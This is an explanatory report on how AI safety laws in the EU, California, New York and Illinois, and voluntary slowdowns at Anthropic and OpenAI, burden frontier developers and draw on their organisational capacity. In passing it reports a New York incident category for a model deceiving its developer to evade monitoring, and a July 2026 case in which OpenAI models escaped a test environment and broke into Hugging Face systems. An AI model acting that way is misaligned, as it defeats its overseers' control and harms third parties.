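# Regulatory burden and organisational capacity in AI developers

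## What AI developers do and what they are required to do

Regulatory burden is the money, staff time and attention that following a rule takes up, along with the delay and uncertainty it causes. Organisational capacity is what an organisation can do well at one time with its people, knowledge, equipment and decision-making structure. Both ideas are much older than AI, but they have begun to matter for AI developers because these companies now have safety duties that barely existed at the start of 2025. The European Union's duties for the makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws of their own.

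The companies most affected are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A mandate is any safety or compliance requirement that such a company treats as binding, whether it comes from a statute, a contract or the company's own published policy.

### From research to release

Work on a new model begins with research, in which small teams test changes to the model's design, data or training method in cheap runs and keep those that look likely to work at scale. The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. This can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Data teams prepare the material, and infrastructure engineers keep the machines running. Pretraining produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Security staff guard the weights because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run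 the model. In post-training, researchers make the model usable by training it with example answers, feedback on its output, and tasks that a computer can mark.

While the model is being developed, evaluation teams measure what it can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Red teams attack it as a hostile user would, and safeguards engineers build the filters and monitoring that limit misuse. The company's own staff often start using the model for coding and experiments well before customers do. Senior managers decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a description of it and its test results, usually called a system card. After release, product and incident-response staff watch how people use it.

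A developer may have one model on sale, a second in testing and a third in training at the same time, and all three may need the same specialist in biological risk. Research, training and deployment are a developer's core work. People in the field disagree about whether safety research is core work too, partly because some of it, such as work on getting a model to follow instructions, directly improves the product.

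### Where mandates come from

Law is the most visible source of requirements on AI developers, but several others came earlier or work differently. A government agency that buys access to a model can write conditions on security or permitted uses into the contract, and these bind only companies that want the sale. Legislators tend to treat procurement separately from regulation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would stop states from adding certain duties for developers but would not affect state procurement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

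Companies also sign voluntary commitments. The main one in Europe is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes ways to meet the legal duties there. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company can decline to sign the code, but the legal duties still apply to it.

The last source is the developer's own safety framework, a published document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability. A typical commitment is to hold back any model that could help a novice make a pathogen until stronger safeguards are in place. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first framework in 2023, before any law required one. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety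 and Education (RAISE) Act* later described the practice as industry best practice among major developers, but added that not all of them give consistent and sufficient information.

New York's law, like the one in Illinois, allows fines against a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A safety team's statement of intent can therefore become grounds for a penalty. The company may still revise the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so it keeps a good deal of control over how much the framework requires of it.

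### The laws in December 2026

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

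For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and access to a model, require mitigation, and restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it questions providers about their methods and helps them improve. It reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. For a developer in good standing, much of the regulatory burden in Europe probably consists of explaining its methods to officials.

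The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, came into force in late July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring, to new deadlines in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on their provider's own model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model should therefore have fewer dealings with national authorities.

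All three American state laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and put most of their duties on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's bill originally had a separate test, training costs above $100 million, but lawmakers dropped it to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or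 the model's escape from control.

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three already in force. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. Large developers, defined by a revenue threshold (PYMNTS, *AI Regulation Gains Momentum With California's New Law*), must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*. The act also protects whistleblowers. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

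New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer's framework must describe in detail how it handles ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from using its models internally. The developer must send a summary of any assessment of those internal risks to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule. It must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop or deploy a frontier model in New York, which for most companies is a bigger threat than a fine.

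Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and that period can start once they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm. The fourth, which may not involve harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deciding within 72 hours whether that has happened takes people who understand the model well.

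Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its filing and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The version that the state Senate engrossed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted material and bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. An employee who raises a concern anonymously must get monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors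 must see the disclosures every quarter.

Lawyers describe the combined effect of the three laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard, while Levi and colleagues write of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, because the framework requirements are similar but the administrative duties differ. The ten framework topics match almost word for word in the New York and Illinois texts, so one document can probably serve both states. But a developer can have to report the same incident within 15 days in one state and within 72 hours in two others, to different agencies. New York requires developers to renew their disclosure statement every two years, and Illinois requires it every year. Both texts would let a developer satisfy some or all of the duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard,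 but Congress has not passed one.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates AI auditors. It creates a class of state-designated "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. Developers do have a legal incentive, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that under a companion law, AB 1405, only registered auditors may carry out such compliance audits from 2029.

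| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; more for the most advanced models | Documentation; for the most advanced, notification, risk assessment and mitigation | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission; WSGR Data Advisor |
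| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million | Law Commentary; BillTrack50 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours, quarterly summaries, filing every two years | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York State Senate |
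| Illinois SB 315 | Same | As New York, with yearly filing and a yearly audit | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | As New York | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek state designation | None for developers; audits stay voluntary | Designation criteria due May 2027 | None for developers | GovBuddy; Mondaq |

Developers may face further requirements. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel Newsom had convened recommended mandatory independent testing, a 48-hour deadline for incident reports and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not law. In Congress that month, one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act proposed that it should not override stronger state laws.

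### Four kinds of duty

The number of laws is a poor measure of the work they create, because each law mixes duties that fall to different people. These duties are of four kinds: to disclose, to assess, to protect, and to submit to outside checking.

Lawyers, policy staff and whoever writes the system card do most of the disclosure work. Some of it is trivial, such as listing the release date and supported languages in the transparency report New York requires, and a system card with the same information counts as compliance. The risk summaries take more care because the law penalises materially false or misleading statements, and the lawyers who check the summaries need answers from researchers.

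Assessment needs evaluation researchers, experts in fields such as virology or network security, and computing time that other teams also want. None of the three state laws prescribes a particular test. They require the developer to say how it sets its thresholds and judges its models, and then to do what it said. A company with an ambitious framework has therefore assigned itself more work than a company with a vague one. (Legal theorists call law that prescribes procedures instead of outcomes reflexive law.)

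Protection means securing the model weights, building safeguards and responding to incidents. Security and safeguards engineers do this work, which is never finished. It can also hinder colleagues who do no compliance work, for instance when tighter control of the weights makes an experiment slower to set up.

Outside checking takes short periods of work from nearly everyone at the developer. Lawyers negotiate access, engineers prepare a secure place to work, and managers answer questions, because Illinois requires the auditor to examine whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. How much the developer learns depends on who does the checking. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Illinois's rules on fees and financial interests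 remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still picks its auditor. The California panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors instead.

The thresholds depend little on how many such people a company has. A developer whose revenue has just passed $500 million has the same duties under state law as Google. For that smaller company, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the cost of complying may well concern it more than the penalty.

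New York's requirement for a quarterly summary of risks from internal use could affect developers differently. One developer might already track how its staff use unreleased models, and the deadline might get it to finish an analysis that managers kept putting off. At another, the four people who understand the subject might have to interrupt their tests of a model due out that month to write the summary, and so test it less thoroughly. A third might give the job to a compliance writer, who produces an accurate document that no researcher reads. All three would have met the requirement on time. It remains unclear what causes these different results and whether anyone outside the companies could detect them.

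## What counts as a regulatory burden

The burden of a rule includes the work that staff delay to comply with it, as well as the money spent. If a specialist postpones a model test to write New York's quarterly risk summary, the developer's accounts will not show the delay, though they would show the salary of a compliance writer who did the same work. Published estimates of the cost of AI rules mostly count salaries, fees and software, because these are easy to count, so an estimate can be right about the money and still miss most of the burden.

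### The parts of a burden

Direct spending goes on auditors, lawyers, software and, for an AI developer, computing. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a system that inspects what its models do when they use tools inside the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing it monitors. That percentage applies only to the monitored computing, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

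Moving staff to new tasks takes time from their other work, which is easy to overlook because they are already on the payroll. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved the engineers to securing its systems. The engineers presumably earned the same as before, but OpenAI lost whatever the paused projects would have achieved in that time, and that loss doesn't appear in any budget.

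Senior staff's attention is worth counting separately because a company can hire more compliance staff but cannot quickly find more people with the knowledge and authority to stop a training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to use by staff to public release. An advisory group and a board committee may then look at the result. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This presumably requires someone who understands the model to be available at all hours.

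Delay is a burden even when it involves no compliance work, and it is a heavier burden when competitors are close. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same delay would matter much less to a company with a two-year lead.

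Uncertainty about what a rule means creates work before anyone starts to comply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that a company has to pay someone to understand the EU AI Act before it can change its systems. For example, the Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and having some autonomy, which leaves doubt about whether software that only advises a human decision-maker qualifies. A cautious company might follow rules that do not apply to it, while a less cautious one might add a human reviewer so that it can argue the rules do not apply.

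Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct of this sort, which falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In one of their older examples, Chrysler spaced the wheels of a 2001 car so that it would count as a light truck, a category with easier environmental requirements. The design work was a cost of the rule but did nothing for the environment.

Official guidance can reduce the uncertainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But CSET also finds that the code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", so signing probably means more work overall.

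Overlapping rules create a burden that no single rule imposes, and no legislature is responsible for the total. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American states already set different deadlines for incident reports and that the EU code sets its own according to severity. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* says the code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each deadline is easy to defend on its own, but a developer whose model had caused a breach might have to check the incident against several definitions while its engineers were still trying to contain the damage.

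Regulation can also leave a company with overlapping documents. Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for California's SB 53 although it already had its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that a company will write one version for the law and another "for real". It may also be what cautious lawyers recommend. Either way, the company has to keep the two documents consistent.

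### Fixed costs and company size

Suppose that complying with a rule takes six full-time staff, whatever the size of the company. Those six would be half the staff of a 12-person company and 0.12 percent of the staff of a company with 5,000 employees. Some compliance work does grow with the company, so a slightly better model adds a fraction v of the workforce to a fixed number of people, F. Compliance then takes F/N + v of the staff of a company with N employees. If F is six and v is 1 percent, that is 51 percent of the small company's staff and 1.12 percent of the large one's, and the difference is due entirely to the fixed term.

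Reading the law, writing a safety framework and negotiating with an auditor are mostly fixed costs. Monitoring is mostly a variable cost. A start-up has to build or buy the monitoring software first, but 20 percent more computing for each monitored task is the same proportional increase for a start-up as for OpenAI. The argument that regulation burdens small firms disproportionately is therefore much stronger against paperwork than against safeguards.

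Headcount can also understate a rule's burden on a large company. If the six people must be specialists in biological risk, and the company with 5,000 employees has eight of them, the rule takes up 0.12 percent of its staff but three quarters of its biological-risk team.

### The European cost estimates

Discussions of what AI regulation costs often cite two figures, €400,000 and 17 percent of development costs, which come from separate calculations about different things. Yew and colleagues give both as upper estimates for the EU AI Act and join them with "put differently", as if they were the same amount. They would be the same only for a system that cost about €2.4 million to develop.

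*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) credits the 17 percent figure to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The figure originally comes from a study for the European Commission, which estimated the cost of meeting the requirements in the Act's first draft for one AI system that took about €170,000 to develop. The extra work on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy came to about €29,000, or 17 percent. Laurer and colleagues wrote their paper partly to correct how people were using the figure. It was a maximum for a company that did none of this work already, and it applied only to "high-risk" systems, which the Commission expected to be a small minority.

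Marino and Lane attribute the €400,000 figure to a 2024 article by Koh and colleagues, but it also dates from 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, calculated it for a business with €10 million in turnover that used one high-risk system. Most of the money was for setting up a quality management system from scratch. A company that already had one, as many makers of medical devices and machinery do, would have paid far less.

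Neither figure is much use for estimating the burden on frontier developers. The 2021 draft had no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those after ChatGPT appeared, so the 2021 work could not have included their cost. The amounts are also on the wrong scale. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a training run large enough to fall under SB 53 would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, and €400,000 is well under 1 percent of an $80 million run. Applying the 17 percent to that run would give more than $13 million, but nothing in the 2021 work suggests that documentation costs rise in proportion to chip costs. In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, but its estimate has the same limitation because it is also for a high-risk system.

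The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) comes closest to a relevant estimate. It put the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a general-purpose model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The Future Society, a nonprofit, was arguing for stricter rules at the time, but it says its assumptions were conservative, and it costed the European Parliament's version of the duties, the most demanding one then under discussion. The final Act and the Code of Practice came later and differ from that version.

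A more basic problem with these percentages is that total investment in a frontier model is so large that almost any staff cost looks negligible beside it. If the few people who can run a biological evaluation spend a month on documents, the evaluation is delayed by a month, even though their pay for that time is a tiny share of the training budget.

There is very little data on the burden of more recent rules. The EU code says only that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act costs a developer. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch", which is plausible but doesn't measure the burden.

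California has done more to assess the cost of other technology rules. It commissioned economists to estimate the cost of new regulations under its consumer privacy law, according to *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. SB 53's main duties are set out in the statute itself rather than in regulations, so they may never have needed such an assessment.

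Critics of regulation have produced their own cost estimates. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, and got between $2 million and $6 million per company over ten years. The bill would have covered ordinary businesses using ordinary software, possibly including Excel workbooks, so these figures don't show what a frontier safety law would cost. The estimates also vary enough to suggest that they depended heavily on the assumptions behind each one.

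### Costs that are the purpose of a rule

Some rules are meant to impose delay or expense, though all of these estimates treat both as things to minimise. A speed limit works by making journeys longer, while the hour a driver spends renewing a licence is a by-product. One way to tell burden from intended restraint is to imagine that complying took no time or money. If software could write an accurate incident report in a second, the state would still get its report and nobody would be worse off, so the time spent writing it is a burden. A waiting period would be useless if a developer could get through it in a second, so the delay is intended restraint.

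Restraint still takes time and people, and too much of it could damage a company just as paperwork can. But the argument against it is different. Someone who objects to a long form thinks the state could get the same benefit with less paperwork, while someone who objects to a waiting period has to show that its benefit doesn't justify the delay, not just that it slows the company down.

The measures Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 combine burden and restraint. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that developers should "slow down enough to navigate it safely" and described Anthropic's own steps. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment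 (making models behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. It was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

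The 14-day wait is restraint in the strict sense, since the company gains nothing from it except the time. The staff transfers are different because Anthropic wants secure systems and well-behaved models, though it would presumably be glad to get them with 20 people instead of 100. Whether the transfers took anything from the company's core work depends on whether that work includes safety research. If it does, Anthropic only rearranged its core work; otherwise, core work lost more than 100 people, some of them senior.

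The six-week delay is harder to classify. Anthropic said it needed the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. That makes the delay look like a burden, since a company with more security engineers might have needed only three weeks. But Amodei also believes the whole industry is moving too fast, which would make at least some of the delay restraint. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that measure, a six-week delay now means forgoing about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

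Reports differ on how much Anthropic held back from customers. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a narrower hold, on some newer models, until the filters that catch misuse improve. It also notes that Anthropic had released two models as recently as 9 November.

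In July 2026, according to Inc. Russia, several OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure computing environments. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the new environments, which implies that the restrictions had interrupted some of that research too.

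Part of this followed from OpenAI's own safety framework, which sets a "Critical" level for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August the company decided that its upcoming Astra model might reach that level and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. In this report's terms, the published policy functioned as a mandate.

In its November account of its safety process, OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow down releases and presents this as a trade-off for greater confidence. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in September that progress should be slower than it could be, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). The hold on OpenAI's largest run lasts until the company has enough evidence that the model is safe to train. Better tests and more people to run them would therefore shorten the hold, whereas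 Anthropic's wait is fixed at 14 days regardless of how good the tests are.

### What self-imposed delays can show about law

No statute required these delays, but they show that the largest developers can stop important training for weeks, reassign more than 100 technical staff, and still release products. Anyone who claims that a legal requirement on this scale would cripple such a company has to explain why it would harm the company so much more than what Anthropic and OpenAI did voluntarily.

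A voluntary delay may be less of a burden than a mandatory one because the company chooses when to delay. It can delay a run when its chips have other work to do, transfer the people it can best spare, and change its mind if the burden is too great. Lawmakers set a deadline without knowing any of this. But a voluntary delay also gives an advantage to every rival that does not join in. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown in August with a competitor that was speeding up, and according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point. A law that bound all of them would remove much of this disadvantage. Estimates based on voluntary delays therefore probably understate the burden of a rigid rule and overstate the disadvantage of falling behind, and it is hard to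 say which error is larger.

Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. But the same post notes that Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic accepts that there was some delay.

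Anthropic's share price doesn't show what the delay cost either. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, but that may not mean investors saw restraint as good for the company. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. If the announcement did help the price, that would be another difference from a legal mandate, since a company gets little credit for a delay it had no choice about.

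Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, during which a new model with significantly greater capabilities could not contribute to research on future models. The argument for requiring it is that one company without adequate safeguards could put the public at risk even if all the others had them. Anthropic's own 14-day wait will test part of this idea. The company may learn how much its researchers lose by working with an older model, and how hard it is in practice to separate safety research from capabilities research.

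Multiplying the burden of the experiment by five does not give the burden of the proposed rule. A two-week wait may overlap with checks that Anthropic would have made anyway, in which case it adds very little burden, whereas ninety days is about as long as the gap between one leading US company and the next.

### Do costly rules protect the largest companies?

Companies that ask for demanding rules are often the ones that can best afford to comply. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation convenient for Anthropic's opponents and judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

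Supporters of a rule may well be sincere, but the rule can still keep competitors out. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks that many in the industry hold their views on safety "very genuinely" but fears that they could form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies began to call for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were undercutting them on price. Altman has conceded some of this. Inc. Russia reports him as saying that the main difficulty is finding a way to slow down that doesn't let the largest developers close the market or look like collusion.

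Defenders of the state laws reply that the $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's targets them. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and *SB 53 FAQs* named only two companies known to meet that draft's tests, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would cover only developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. For a start-up below the threshold, the fixed cost of the main duties is zero. The six-staff comparison then favours the small company, at least until it grows past the threshold and takes on all the duties at once.

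Exempting small companies is a good answer to the argument from fixed costs, but a weaker one to the worry about who decides what counts as safe. Anthropic's proposal would let a government agency block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk, and the agency would probably learn what good practice looks like from the companies that already have large safety teams. If good practice came to include monitoring every user, developers of open-weight models could not comply, because they lose control of a model once people have downloaded it. The exemption would not help a large developer that releases its weights.

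The proposed waiting period complicates the objection, because it would hurt the leaders most. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. A 90-day wait would not stop all progress at the leading companies, but it could give away a good part of that lead, which is an odd request from a company that only wants protection. However, Amodei also wants to keep export controls on the chips that Chinese developers need, and these would hold back the rivals that gain most from the wait. A wait that applied to all the American companies would leave their order much as it is now, which is close to what von Thun fears.

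## What organisational capacity is and how it runs out

A duty that takes one developer a few spare hours can delay another's release by a month because the two differ in organisational capacity. Capacity is hard to judge from money or headcount, which outsiders usually rely on because they are easier to find out. A company needs time to turn money into trained staff, and its headcount does not show how few people can do a particular job.

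According to a Bloomberg opinion column that Mint carried in 2026, about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of the protein-folding work that earned its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize. A rule that kept those dozen people busy for a year would have occupied 0.3 percent of the staff, but it might have prevented the company's most celebrated result.

### Slack

Richard Cyert and James March made slack a central idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition of groups with conflicting interests, such as managers, workers and shareholders, each of which needs a minimum of pay or influence to stay. Slack is the resources the company has beyond what it needs to keep the coalition together. One way to gauge it is to ask a manager how much a department's output would fall if its staff spent a tenth of their time on unrelated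 work.

*A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) recounts how Cyert and March used slack, meaning a company's spare resources, to explain why one of their predictions had failed. They had assumed that companies look for new ideas when something goes wrong, so unsuccessful companies should innovate more than successful ones, but the evidence of the time did not support this. Their explanation was that success creates slack, which is "a source of funds for innovations that would not be approved" when money is tight.

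Some safety work is like those innovations. An analysis of the risks from using a model internally, for example, may be valuable, but it rarely solves a problem that a manager has this week. Unless a developer has slack, it has to drop either the analysis or some other work.

Four years before Cyert and March, the economist Edith Penrose explained why growing companies keep producing slack. Staff get faster at a task as they learn it, which frees time the company already pays for. According to Pitelis, Penrose also argued that growth is limited because only managers who know a company well can plan its expansion, and the company cannot hire such people on the open market. A developer that has grown quickly may therefore have plenty of money but very few people who can direct how to spend it.

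Too much slack can also do harm. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations and found that departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal. They proposed that slack encourages people to experiment but also weakens the discipline that stops bad projects. In a second article, based on survey data from 264 departments, Nohria and Gulati (1997) argued that scarcity discourages any experiment whose success is uncertain, while abundance leads to complacency and lax controls.

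Two companies are a narrow basis for a general rule, and it is hard to tell from survey answers whether slack led to innovation or innovative departments attracted more resources. Later studies disagree about both the direction and the size of the effect. *Organizational slack*, an analysis of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies between 1997 and 2005, found the opposite shape, a U, in which companies with middling slack performed worst. It measured company performance, whereas Nohria and Gulati measured innovation, so both results could be right.

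None of these studies measured compliance, and they do not show how much slack an AI developer should keep. Having none is a problem, though, because a fully occupied team can take on a new duty only by doing less of something else. The argument against too much slack is more speculative. *The silence of the slacked* (2025) argues that slack cushions a company from outside pressure and so can weaken signals that it ought to notice. For example, a developer with a large compliance staff might absorb a new safety law so smoothly that no research manager has to think about it.

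### Knowledge that a company cannot buy quickly

Spare staff are of little use if they do not understand what a rule requires. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. They drew partly on evidence from psychology, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students new to programming.

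Their statistical work was about research spending, so applying the idea to legal duties is an extension, though it seems a reasonable one. New York's law requires a developer to describe its capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which it will add safeguards. A company that has tested models against such thresholds for years can start writing at once, while a newcomer has to work out what a sensible threshold would be.

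A company's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", people who follow developments outside the company and translate them for colleagues. A lawyer who explains a new statute to researchers is a gatekeeper. This saves everyone else from reading statutes, but it works only if the researchers know enough to understand the explanation. It also works less well when the field is changing fast, because the gatekeeper may not know which colleague needs new information. Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a broader range of staff to outside developments in such conditions.

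Hiring adds capacity slowly because much of the knowledge that matters is specific to one company, such as how its systems behave and whom to ask about them, and most of it is unwritten. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing considerable delays before new technical staff are fully part of a company's work, and they expect consultants and acquisitions to have similar limits. A developer that learns in October of a duty starting in January can hire a virologist in time, but probably not one who also understands its models.

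A company that neglects a fast-moving field can also get stuck, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". It knows too little to see why new developments matter, so it doesn't invest, and catching up becomes more expensive each year. They add that a company needs some absorptive capacity to judge how much that capacity is worth. For example, a developer that has never employed anyone who understands biological weapons may honestly believe that it doesn't need to.

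### Attention

In a 1971 essay quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon said that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", much as an abundance of rabbits leads to a shortage of lettuce. Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the people who receive it. Simon suggested that his friends count the time they spent reading the *New York Times* as well as its price.

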